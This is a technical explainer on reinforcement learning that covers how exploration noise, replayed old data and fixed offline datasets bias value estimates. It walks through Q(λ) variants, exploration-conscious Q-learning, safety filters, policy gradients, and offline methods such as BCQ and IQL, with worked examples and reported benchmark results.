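Kozuno and colleagues offer the explanation that, in practice, the behaviour policy improves along with the estimates. They prove that Peng's Q(λ) converges to an optimal policy if the backups are exact and each round replaces a fraction α of the old behaviour with the current greedy policy, where α is at least 1 − λ. For λ = 0.9, replacing a tenth of the behaviour per round is enough. They suspect that the lower limit on α is unnecessary.

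This result covers behaviour that lags behind the greedy policy, but not an agent that keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate, because its behaviour never becomes fully greedy. The bias towards λε remains for such an agent, and may even be desirable if the agent will act with the same noise later.

Their experiments show both sides of the trade-off. In one, the agent moves down a binary tree with a reward of 1 at the far left and 0.5 at the far right. The fixed behaviour policy goes left only 30% of the time. One-step backups find the better reward in shallow trees, but λ = 1 soon fails to find it as the depth increases. With five moves, going left and then following the behaviour policy reaches the reward of 1 with probability 0.3^4, so the first move left is worth about 0.008, while going right is worth 0.12.

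The methods rank differently in deep trees. With ten moves, the behaviour policy reaches the left reward about six times in a million attempts and the right one about 28,000 times. Kozuno and colleagues found that λ = 1 still learned to collect 0.5 at this depth, although its values were biased. The one-step method and Retrace, which shortens returns that the target policy would be unlikely to produce, learned nothing useful.

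They also added the different returns to TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and trained it on simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. Peng's Q(λ) always ranked among the top two methods on the standard tasks shown, counting ties, and beat all the alternatives on versions with sparse rewards. These tests measure how quickly and how well the agents learned, but they do not separate the benefit of passing rewards back faster from any benefit of accounting for the agent's own noise.

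Daley's gated version of Q(λ) lets the designer choose an amount of bias between Watkins' and Peng's. When the agent takes a non-greedy action, the program multiplies λ by a factor χ between 0 and 1 instead of setting it to zero. Entering the room would then be worth 10(1 − λχε). Daley found that intermediate values of χ gave faster early learning than either extreme in a 19-state random walk, which is a small task. Daley still thinks uncorrected bias limits how long a return can safely be.

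### When one round of improvement aims too low

In the room task, an agent does worse because of its past exploration. Past choices can mislead an agent in the same way without any randomness. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state, three actions and γ = 0.9. One action ends the episode with no reward, another ends it with a reward of 10, and the third gives a reward of 9 and leaves the agent in the same state. Repeating the third action forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

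The current policy always ends the episode with no reward, so V^π is 0. Under Q^π, taking the 10 is worth 10. Taking the repeatable reward is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, because Q^π is the value of taking one action and then following the current policy, which ends the episode with no reward at the next step. An agent that acts greedily on these exact values takes the 10.

The agent's policy now earns 10, up from 0, but this is still 80 less than the best policy earns. A second round of exact evaluation corrects this. The value of the state is now 10, so the repeatable action is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, more than the 10 for stopping. The agent switches to repeating and earns 90.

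The mistake is the reverse of Q-learning's. Q^π is accurate for the policy that the agent is about to abandon, but it does not account for the agent choosing better when it returns to the same state. In the wait-or-go task this pessimism helped, because it showed how much an agent loses if it keeps delaying. Here it undervalues a plan that is worthwhile only if the agent sticks to it. Oren and colleagues use the example to show that a greedy step on exact values is not always the best possible change to a policy, even when the policy can change in only one state. They also prove that it is the best change if the agent can never return to that state.

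This happens only if the starting policy is very poor. If that policy took the repeatable action more than one time in nine and otherwise stopped with nothing, the first greedy step would already produce a policy that repeats the action. A uniformly random policy is worth about 9, which is more than enough for this.

Exact evaluation also corrects the mistake more easily than learning from experience does. After the first improvement, the agent's estimate for the repeatable action stays at 9 until it tries that action again. With ε = 0.1, it tries the action by chance about once in 30 decisions. At a learning rate of 0.1, two of these tries typically raise the estimate above 10. If the agent stops exploring after the first improvement, or the designer stops the process there, the agent will keep choosing the 10 over the repeatable action.

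### Reusing old data

Deep reinforcement learning programs usually keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes this reuse of data from earlier policies as the reason off-policy methods need less experience. SARSA loses much of this advantage because the stored next actions come from earlier versions of the agent.

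Suppose a buffer stores transitions in which the agent enters the room, half from when ε was 0.95 and half from when it was 0.05. Replaying the stored next actions gives an estimated value of 5 for entering, but the agent now explores at 0.05 and would average 9.5. Using an uncorrected two-step return leads to the same error.

Expected SARSA can learn the current policy's value from old data because it can recompute the average over next actions with the current probabilities. It takes only the state, action, reward and next state from the stored record, and none of these depend on the agent's later choices. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic's one-step target can use data from any policy, since it uses the current policy only at the next state. Multi-step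 targets follow the recorded actions, so without a correction their bias depends on the age of the data.

In the room task, an agent that learns the value of its own policy doesn't have to keep avoiding the room because of an outdated estimate. Once ε falls to 0.1, replaying a single old record of entering gives an Expected SARSA target of 9, so the agent can change its preference without going back. This requires accurate estimates for both actions inside the room, which the agent has if it has already tried them. Old records don't help if the room has changed.

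Methods that adjust the policy directly from recorded actions have a similar problem. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the bias from reused data in terms of the age of the policy and the size of the buffer. A larger buffer provides more data to learn from, but it also keeps the agent's old behaviour in the estimates for longer.

### Policies that keep changing their minds

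The convergence results for SARSA assume that a table stores a separate value for each state-action pair. When the estimates share parameters, the agent's choices determine which estimates the program fits best, and those estimates in turn determine the agent's choices. This loop may have no stable point.

Suppose an agent can go right for a reward of 2, which ends the episode, or go left for −1.5 and then press a button for 2. Going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0.5. The approximator estimates the value of going right as θ and the value of pressing the button as 2θ, and it uses a separate parameter for going left. The agent explores with ε = 0.1, and the program fits the estimates fully before the agent changes its policy.

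| Preferred action while collecting data | Fitted θ | Estimate for right | Estimate for left | Next preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.15 | left |
| left | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.53 | right |

When the agent goes right, most of the data pull θ towards 2. The button then appears to be worth 3.65, which makes the left route look better. Once the agent goes left, θ has to fit the button's value, and the right route looks better again. The agent alternates between the routes forever, even if θ is updated in small steps after every action.

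Q-learning would behave the same way here, because the button is the only action available after going left. The alternation comes from collecting data with a policy that keeps changing. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, report that both Q-learning and SARSA can oscillate in this way. Different runs can also settle on different policies, possibly including the worst one. Unlike a strictly on-policy learner, a Q-learner can train on data from a fixed policy. If that data contains equal numbers of trips to the left and right, θ settles at 1.2 and the agent correctly prefers to go right.

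*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) recounts Gordon's (2001) proof that SARSA's oscillation is bounded for linear approximators when the policy changes only between episodes. The estimates end up in a bounded region, where they move among the approximate values of the finitely many ε-greedy policies. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) cautions that this region may be large, but contrasts this with Q-learning, whose estimates can diverge.

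Part of the trouble is that an ε-greedy agent changes its behaviour abruptly when a different action's estimated value becomes the highest. The convergence proofs that *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* discusses require action probabilities that change gradually with the estimates. A softmax policy can meet this requirement. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even.

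In the example, a softmax policy with T = 0.1 has a balance point where the agent goes left 27% of the time, and the estimates fitted at that split lead the policy to produce the same split. With correct values, the agent would almost never go left. A smoother policy can allow learning to settle, but it does not help the shared parameter represent the two routes more accurately.

It is also hard to keep the policy changing gradually as exploration fades. According to *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), linear SARSA can approximate Q* only if exploration decays slowly to zero while the policy continues to meet the smoothness conditions. But a nearly greedy policy switches almost completely when the order of two close estimates changes, so the conditions become harder to meet as the agent approaches the behaviour that Q* assumes.

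## Finding the best policy the agent can carry out

SARSA learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its exploration, and so arrives at the best policy for an exploring agent. An algorithm can also aim for that policy directly by maximising reward only over behaviour the agent can carry out. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) does this for an agent with a fixed exploration mechanism, by turning the problem into an ordinary decision process that standard methods can solve.

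### Building the noise into the environment

Suppose the agent follows a policy π, but at each step, with probability ε, a fixed noise policy π₀ picks the action instead. If π₀ is uniformly random, this is ε-greedy exploration. Q-learning optimizes π as if there were no noise. Shani and colleagues instead look for the π that earns the most with the noise included.

To find it, they define a surrogate decision process with the same states and actions but with the noise mixed into the rewards and transitions:

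r_ε(s, a) = (1 − ε) r(s, a) + ε r_π₀(s),

P_ε(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s′ | s, a) + ε P_π₀(s′ | s).

Here r_π₀(s) and P_π₀(s′ | s) are the average reward and transition probabilities when π₀ picks the action. Choosing a in the surrogate has the same consequences, on average, as choosing a in the original task and sometimes having it replaced by an action from π₀. The value of π in the surrogate therefore equals the value the noisy agent gets by following π in the original task, so an optimal policy for the surrogate is the best policy under that noise.

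In the hallway task with ε = 0.2, a random press earns 1 on average. In the surrogate, choosing the rewarded button is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and choosing any other button is worth 0.2. An agent that chooses the panel room gets there 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in the plain room, so choosing the panel room is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × 9) = 7.45. Choosing the plain room is worth 8.03. These two room values equal the noisy agent's returns from the opening section, so maximising in the surrogate leads the agent to choose the plain room, which is the better choice.

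The surrogate is a simple modified-action decision process, in which the modification depends only on the current state and choice.

### Two kinds of Q-value

An agent can learn the best noisy policy without building the surrogate explicitly. Shani and colleagues give two ways to do this, which differ in whether the Q-value is for the action the agent carried out or the action it chose.

Their Expected approach uses the action carried out. Its backup is

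Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ(1 − ε) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + γε Σ_a′ π₀(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

For uniform noise, this is the Expected SARSA backup of an ε-greedy agent. John (1994) and Littman and colleagues (1997) had already proposed the same algorithm. Expected SARSA usually decays ε to zero, but Shani and colleagues keep it constant and treat the resulting policy as the goal.

The Surrogate approach uses the action chosen. Its simplest form is ordinary Q-learning with the chosen action in the record, which may leave a greedy agent's other actions without updates. The full algorithm avoids this by learning a second table of Q-values with the Expected backup.

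When the noise picks the action, the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent had chosen, so the algorithm updates the surrogate values of all actions in that state. When the chosen action takes effect, the algorithm updates that action's surrogate value from the observed outcome. It moves the surrogate value of every other action towards that action's entry in the second table, which estimates what the action would have been worth if carried out. Shani and colleagues prove that both tables converge under the usual conditions on learning rates.

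The two kinds of Q-value are related by

Q_surrogate(s, a) = (1 − ε) Q_expected(s, a) + f(s),

where f(s) depends only on the state. They therefore rank the actions in the same order. In the hallway, the Expected values are 7.38 and 8.1, and the Surrogate values are 7.45 and 8.03. The action gap shrinks from 0.72 to 0.58.

The approaches require different knowledge of the noise. The Expected backup needs ε and π₀. The full Surrogate algorithm also needs a signal at each step showing whether the noise intervened. The simple form needs only a record of what the agent chose, so it could work for a worn motor whose faults nobody has measured, if the agent tries every choice often enough.

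### What happens when the noise is switched off

A policy trained for noise may be too cautious once the noise is gone. In the hallway, the agent still heads for the plain room and earns 8.1, although it could now earn 9 in the panel room.

Shani and colleagues prove that reducing the noise never makes their optimal policy perform worse than it did at the training noise level. With less noise, the agent more often takes the action it chose instead of one drawn from π₀, and its choice is at least as good as an average action from π₀.

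The improvement isn't always steady. In their counterexample, the first branch always gives 0.8, while the second gives 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The noise policy always picks the second branch and then the wrong action. At a noise level of 25%, the best policy chooses the first branch. The table below leaves out a one-step discount.

| Noise when the agent acts | Return of the policy trained at 25% noise | Best possible return |
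|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 1 |

The agent never enters the better branch without noise. At 10%, the noise sometimes pushes it there, and it then usually picks the right action.

The possible loss depends on how much harm a noise action can do. Let L be the largest expected shortfall, in any state, of an action drawn from π₀. An agent that followed the optimal policy under noise would lose at most εL per step, which adds up to at most εL/(1 − γ). The best noisy policy loses no more than that, and switching off the noise doesn't increase the loss. In the hallway, L is 9 because a random press in the panel room earns 1 instead of 10. The bound is 0.2 × 9/0.1 = 18, twenty times the actual loss of 0.9, because it assumes the agent faces the most dangerous state at every step.

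Errors in the value estimates add a loss of up to 2(1 − ε)γδ/(1 − γ) for the noisy agent, where δ is the largest error. The factor 1 − ε appears because errors don't affect the steps on which the noise picks the action. Shani and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between bias and sensitivity to errors, but they don't prove that the noisy problem is easier to solve.

The guarantee fails for Gaussian noise, which programs for continuous actions often add to the chosen action. Suppose an action is a number that earns a reward of 1 if it lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best choice is to aim at 0, because the noise moves the action into one of the rewarded ranges about 30% of the time. Without noise, aiming at 0 always fails.

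### Cliffs, Atari games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues first tested their algorithms on a cliff grid divided by a barrier with one narrow passage. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the far side and −1 for a fall, which ends the episode. Three cells on the near side also give rewards, but these total at most 0.01 even if the agent collects them forever. An exploration rate of 0.1 worked badly, so they raised it to 0.3. At that rate, both new algorithms improved faster than Q-learning, but the best policy with that much exploration is to stay on the near side and never try for the goal.

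They then used prior knowledge that mistakes near the passage greatly reduce reward. They lowered the exploration rate to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, and kept it at 0.3 elsewhere. This improved both new algorithms but did not help Q-learning.

The deep learning tests used five Atari games in which a wrong action can suddenly end the episode. The only change to double DQN was to its update, which used the simple form of the Surrogate approach. The exploration rate was 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. Each table cell gives the training score, then the test score.

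| Game | Double DQN | Expected | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 / 402 | 356 / 390 | 357 / 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 / −37 | −35 / −19 | −8 / −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 / 1,720 | 794 / 1,638 | 1,908 / 2,686 |
| Qbert | 13,221 / 15,627 | 13,431 / 15,780 | 14,240 / 16,082 |
| Riverraid | 8,602 / 9,049 | 8,811 / 9,491 | 11,476 / 12,846 |

The Surrogate version did clearly better in Fishing Derby, Frostbite and Riverraid, while the Expected version was mostly close to the baseline. In theory both versions lead to the same policy, so accounting for the noise cannot by itself explain the difference. Some of the gain probably comes from training the network on different records. The choice of games favours the method, so the scores don't show how it would do on Atari in general.

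The experiments compared DDPG with its Expected and Surrogate versions on six simulated robot tasks, using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 and ten random seeds. During training, the Surrogate version had a higher average return than DDPG on all six tasks. On the half-cheetah, it also led without noise, by 4,579 to 2,729. On the hopper, it led by 2,566 to 1,864 with noise, but the two were about equal without it, at 3,037 and 3,099, so its advantage there came from coping with the noise.

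### Filters that stay in place

A safety filter also changes the agent's actions, but only some of them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar surrogate, a filtered decision process. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter lets through, this process has rewards r(s, φ(s, a)) and transitions P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)).

They assume a perfect filter, which leaves an action unchanged if the agent can remain safe forever afterwards and otherwise substitutes an action with that property. An agent behind this filter can carry out every safe action and no unsafe ones. Its best policy in the filtered process is therefore as good as the best safe policy in the original task, provided the same filter stays in use after training. With a stricter filter, the agent learns the best behaviour the filter permits, which may be worse.

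Oh and colleagues tested safety filters on a simulated car in two tasks, one that rewards reaching a goal among pillars and another that rewards driving fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulates each proposed action and checks that a learned fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations. The learning algorithm does not need a description of the filter, but the designer must first have a filter that is both safe and permissive.

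*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reverses this setup by making the filter the learner and the control policy part of its environment. The filter chooses a plane that separates allowed from forbidden actions, and its reward encourages it to restrict the control policy as little as possible.

### Reducing exploration to zero

If the noise comes from the agent's own exploration, the designer can remove it, and Q-learning then needs no change. This requires no model of the noise, but it works only for noise the designer controls, so lowering ε does not help when the noise comes from a faulty motor or a supervisor's interventions.

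The difficulty is deciding how fast to do it. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, derive a bound on how many episodes an ε-greedy agent can spend on inferior policies before its data rule them out. In the worst case, for A actions and H steps per episode, the bound grows in proportion to

(A/ε)^H.

With ten steps per episode, halving ε multiplies this by 2^10, or about 1,000. The worst case is when the agent can find a better policy only through a long run of particular random actions. Many tasks are far easier because small changes to the current policy lead to more reward. Dann and colleagues analyse only a fixed ε and leave schedules that lower ε over time for future work.

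Lower exploration can also reduce reward for a time. In *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020) trained DQN to land a simulated spacecraft while reducing ε at a steady rate. The return, averaged over 30 runs, dropped sharply around the time ε reached its final value.

### Following the gradient of the return

Policy-gradient methods do not need Q-values to choose actions. They adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that increases its expected return. After an episode, a typical update is

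θ ← θ + ζ Σ_k ∇log π_θ(a_k | s_k) (γ^k r_k + γ^(k+1) r_(k+1) + …),

where ζ is the step size and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. Actions followed by more reward become more likely. The rewards that follow an action come from what the agent went on to do, including its mistakes. In the hallway task, entering the panel room brings an average return of 7.38, so the update favours the plain room.

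These methods also try only policies that the network can express. In the four-state task, Q-learning pursued a route worth 2 that no expressible policy could follow. A softmax policy with the same two features can improve towards either of two behaviours, depending on its initial parameters. The first is to stop in s1 and continue from s4, which earns up to 0.5. The second is to always continue from s1 and s4 and choose almost at random in s2 and s3, which earns up to about 0.506.

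The second policy is only slightly better in that task, but a local optimum can be much worse than the best policy. Suppose actions between 1 and 2 earn a reward of 1, and actions between 8 and 9 earn a reward of 10. An agent that aims at 1.5 with σ = 0.5 will almost never try an action above 4, so its data will contain no evidence of the larger reward.

Designers often train a policy with noise and then switch the noise off. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, prove that the best noisy policy, used without its noise, falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most

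2L_J √d σ,

where d is the number of action dimensions and L_J measures how strongly the return responds to changes in the actions. They also construct a task where the loss is at least 0.28L_J √d σ, so no general analysis could remove the dependence on σ.

Less noise reduces this loss but slows learning. With the noise level σ fixed, halving the error relative to the best noisy policy multiplies Montenegro and colleagues' bound on the required data by about 8. Halving the error relative to the best deterministic policy also requires a smaller σ, and the bound grows by a factor of 32 or 128, depending on how smooth the task is. These guarantees assume that the return has no local optima much worse than the best policy, so they don't cover the example with two rewards.

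*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same practice to tasks with a limit on costs. It compares noise variances from 0.01 to 1 in training and then switches the noise off. Adding noise to the policy's parameters once per episode made learning more stable than adding it to every action, though too much noise impaired learning. Removing the noise can change the costs as well as the return, so the designer has to check the costs against the limit again.

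Actor-critic methods replace some or all of the observed return with an estimate from a second network, the critic. This estimate can reintroduce the mistaken assumption about the agent's future behaviour. DDPG's critic, for example, values the next state as if the agent will act there without noise. Shani and colleagues point out that A3C, another actor-critic method, instead improves the value of the policy that explores.

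A policy-gradient program doesn't need a description of the constraint, as long as the constraint is active during training and the program records the actions the policy chose. If an override changes an action and the program records the new action as the policy's choice, the update credits the wrong action.

### Fitting a policy to the values

Policy evaluation starts with a policy and estimates its values. Chan and colleagues reverse this. Inverse policy evaluation starts with the current Q-values and looks for the policy that comes closest to producing them:

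minimise over π: ‖ Q(s, a) − E[ r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ] ‖.

Suppose the hallway agent's estimates are 10 for the rewarded button, 0 for the others and 8 for entering the panel room. If the agent always pressed the rewarded button, entering would be worth 9. An estimate of 8 matches a policy that presses that button eight times out of nine. The method would therefore pick this somewhat random policy, whereas a greedy agent would always choose the action with the highest estimate.

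The algorithm alternates between Q-learning updates and gradient steps on the policy. When the policy delivers less than the estimate, a gradient step moves the policy towards higher-valued actions, much like a policy-gradient update. When the policy delivers more, the step moves it away from those actions. Unlike a greedy policy, the fitted policy does not have to switch abruptly when two close estimates change order.

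The method's worst-case guarantee is no better than the one for acting greedily. If every estimate is within 0.05 of Q* and γ is 0.99, Chan and colleagues' bound allows a loss of about 20, compared with 10 for the greedy policy. But in a two-state task, the method learned the optimal policy over a wide range of step sizes, while ε-greedy Q-learning was sensitive to ε.

In their two larger tests, Chan and colleagues used the fitted policy only to set the exploration rate, because acting on the policy directly gave less consistent results. They chose ε in each state so that the agent's behaviour was as random as the fitted policy. This did better than a fixed schedule on the spacecraft task, but the overall difference on a simplified Atari game was not significant.

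Inverse policy evaluation alone does not account for a lasting constraint on the agent. As Q-learning's estimates approach Q*, the fitted policy approaches the optimal policy, whether or not the agent can carry it out. The designer would have to compute the values with a backup that includes the constraint, such as the Expected backup. For a faulty motor, the designer would then need to know how often the fault occurs and which actions it produces.

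## When the agent learns from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states that another policy, the behaviour policy μ, collected earlier. Designers use this approach when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Unlike an agent that acts while it learns, an offline agent can't discover that an estimate is wrong by trying the action.

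The Q-learning backup can run unchanged on a fixed dataset. But it takes the maximum over every action in the next state, including actions that never appear in the data. It may therefore assume that the agent will continue with an action whose consequences nobody has observed.

### Errors that no experience corrects

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. A neural network gives a value for any action, and its value for an unfamiliar action depends on how it generalises from other data. That value can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favours actions whose values are too high, as it does with noisy estimates.

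Suppose an agent starts in the first of three rooms, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In room 1 it can leave for a reward of 2, which ends the episode, or continue to room 2, which leads only to room 3. In room 3 it can pull one of two levers, and either ends the episode. The dataset only includes pulls of the left lever, which gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives 0, but the network estimates its value at 5.

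| Choice | True optimal value | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Room 3: left lever | 1 | 1 |
| Room 3: right lever | 0 | 5 |
| Room 2: continue | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Room 1: continue | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| Room 1: leave | 2 | 2 |

Two backups carry the error from room 3 to room 1, where continuing now looks better than leaving. The agent walks to room 3, pulls the right lever and gets nothing. Both estimates for continuing are wrong even though the data cover those actions fully.

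An online agent would pull the right lever, get nothing and lower its estimate. Offline, the dataset has no record that would correct the estimate of 5. If the program stores its values in a table, an unrecorded action keeps its initial estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset then finds the optimal values of a different task, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives that initial estimate as the reward. So extrapolation error, unlike delusional bias, does not require a limited network. But a network can make the error worse if raising the estimates for rooms 1 and 2 also raises the estimate for the right lever, because each round of backups then starts from a higher number.

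Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG on a simulated one-legged robot to demonstrate the problem. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same growing dataset at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. They also trained agents either on a varied dataset from a complete training run or on data from an expert. In both cases the agent did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The agent trained on expert data soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values it overestimated.

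### Correct values and a restricted agent

Now suppose the right lever really does give 5, so the estimate of 4.05 for continuing from room 1 is the correct Q*-value. But the designer allows the agent to take only recorded actions, because nobody has tested the others. An agent that follows Q* in room 1 still continues, then has to pull the left lever, and gets a discounted reward of 0.81 instead of 2.

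The agent makes the same bad choice as before, but this time the loss comes from the value gap of 4 in room 3. Every value is already exact, so more data would not help, as it would with an extrapolation error.

In both cases, the backup has to exclude the right lever. Forbidding it only when the agent acts leaves room 1's value inflated.

### Restricting the maximum

Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset D contains for the next state:

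Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_(a′: (s′, a′) ∈ D) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

In the three rooms, this gives continuing from room 1 a value of 0.81, so the agent leaves with 2. That value assumes the agent would continue with the best behaviour it can put together from recorded actions.

If the environment is deterministic and the dataset includes an action from every non-final state its transitions reach, the method converges to the best such policy. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The guarantee is weaker when outcomes are random. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 1, but if the dataset contains only one attempt and that attempt was rewarded, the method values the action at 10.

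When actions are continuous, the same action rarely occurs twice in the same state. The deep learning version, BCQ, therefore trains a second network to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones. BCQ samples n of these actions, adjusts each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 it imitates the data, and as both grow it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

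In the original tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy (the one that collected the data) on every dataset, although plain imitation did better on expert data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared offline methods on several Atari games. Existing algorithms generally did worse than the behaviour policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

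### Improving once on the recorded behaviour

Another response is to drop the maximum and learn Q^μ, the value of the behaviour policy, by running SARSA on the recorded next actions. The program then improves the policy once and stops. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this a one-step algorithm, where a "step" is a round of evaluation and improvement, not a step in the environment.

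One of their versions chooses the new policy π to maximise, in each state,

Σ_a π(a | s) Q^μ(s, a) − c · KL(π, μ),

where KL measures how far the new action probabilities are from the recorded ones and c sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(Q^μ(s, a)/c).

An action that μ never takes still has probability zero under the new policy. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as μ. By the performance difference lemma from the opening section, its gain over μ is the expected discounted sum of Q^μ(s_t, a_t) − V^μ(s_t) along its own path, and the formula above makes the expected value of each term at least zero.

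Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared this algorithm with two others, one that repeats the two stages five times and one that alternates between small updates to the values and to the policy. They used D4RL, for years the standard offline benchmark. Its scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The table shows their results averaged over three simulated robots.

| Source of the data | One round | Five rounds | Continual updates |
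|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Repeated improvement did worse except on random data. To see why, suppose that each backup has an error ε(s, a) that depends on the data but not on the policy. The learned values are then

Q̂^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + E_π[ Σ γ^t ε(s_t, a_t) ].

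Errors in the value estimates act like an extra reward. Each round of improvement moves the policy towards actions whose values are overestimated, with errors that tend to be larger where data are scarce, and the next evaluation passes these errors back to earlier states. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. To check this, they trained new value networks on separate data from the same behaviour policy. These networks were also inaccurate for policies far from the data, but they did not have the same bias towards overestimation.

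### A value between the two

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, uses only recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two networks by minimising

L_V = E_D[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s), and

L_Q = E_D[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ].

Here 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, both signs of u get the same weight, so V(s) is the ordinary average over recorded actions and the method learns Q^μ. A higher τ penalises V(s) more for being too low than too high, which raises it. The result is called an expectile. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

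The two losses are separate because applying the uneven weights directly to r + γV(s′) would favour lucky transitions as well as good actions. L_Q first averages over the environment's randomness, so the expectile concerns only the choice of action.

An expectile is also exactly the value of a policy. Setting the derivative of L_V to zero shows that V(s) is a weighted average of action values, in which actions better than V(s) have weight τ and worse ones have weight 1 − τ. IQL therefore assumes that the agent will follow the behaviour policy with the odds of choosing an action better than V(s) multiplied by τ/(1 − τ).

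Suppose both levers in room 3 now appear in the data. The good lever gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing, but the behaviour policy pulled the good lever only 10% of the time.

| Method | Assumed chance of the good lever | Value of room 3 | Value of continuing from room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step improvement | 10% | 1 | 0.81 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 21% | 2.06 | 1.67 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 50% | 5 | 4.05 |
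| IQL, τ = 0.99 | 92% | 9.17 | 7.43 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 100% | 10 | 8.1 |

Leaving room 1 still gives 2, so the agent leaves under the first two methods in the table and continues under the other three. Continuing is correct if the agent will then pull the good lever.

The behaviour IQL assumes can differ from what the agent does, because the program derives the agent's policy in a separate stage. That stage imitates recorded actions, with weights proportional to exp(b(Q − V)), where b is a setting. With τ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the agent pulls the good lever 23% of the time, although its values assume 50%. Continuing from room 1 is then worth only 1.88, which is less than leaving, while the estimate is 4.05. With b = 1, the agent pulls the good lever almost every time and does better than estimated.

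### Assembling good routes from poor ones

The one-step algorithm leaves room 1 because its values are based on the behaviour it is about to abandon, which is also why a single round of improvement aimed too low in Oren and colleagues' example. A second round of evaluation would value room 3 at up to 10 and correct the choice.

This situation is common when no single recorded attempt is good throughout. One attempt may cover the first half of a route and another the second half, and the agent has to join them. Researchers call this stitching. D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, require a lot of stitching. The table gives total scores that Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2021.

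| Tasks | One-step | IQL | Maximum for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion tasks | 684.6 | 692.4 | about 900 |
| Six AntMaze tasks | 125.3 | 378.0 | about 600 |

The methods performed about equally on the locomotion tasks, where many recorded attempts are nearly optimal. Nearly all of the one-step algorithm's AntMaze score came from the two smallest mazes. It scored 0 in the two largest, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. The one-step algorithm's developers produced its results using different network and batch sizes, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

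Kostrikov and colleagues also built a small U-shaped maze and recorded a dataset of one optimal attempt and 99 random ones. Under the behaviour policy, the value of a state falls so quickly with distance from the goal that noise hides the differences between states. IQL with τ = 0.95 estimated values close to the true optimal ones.

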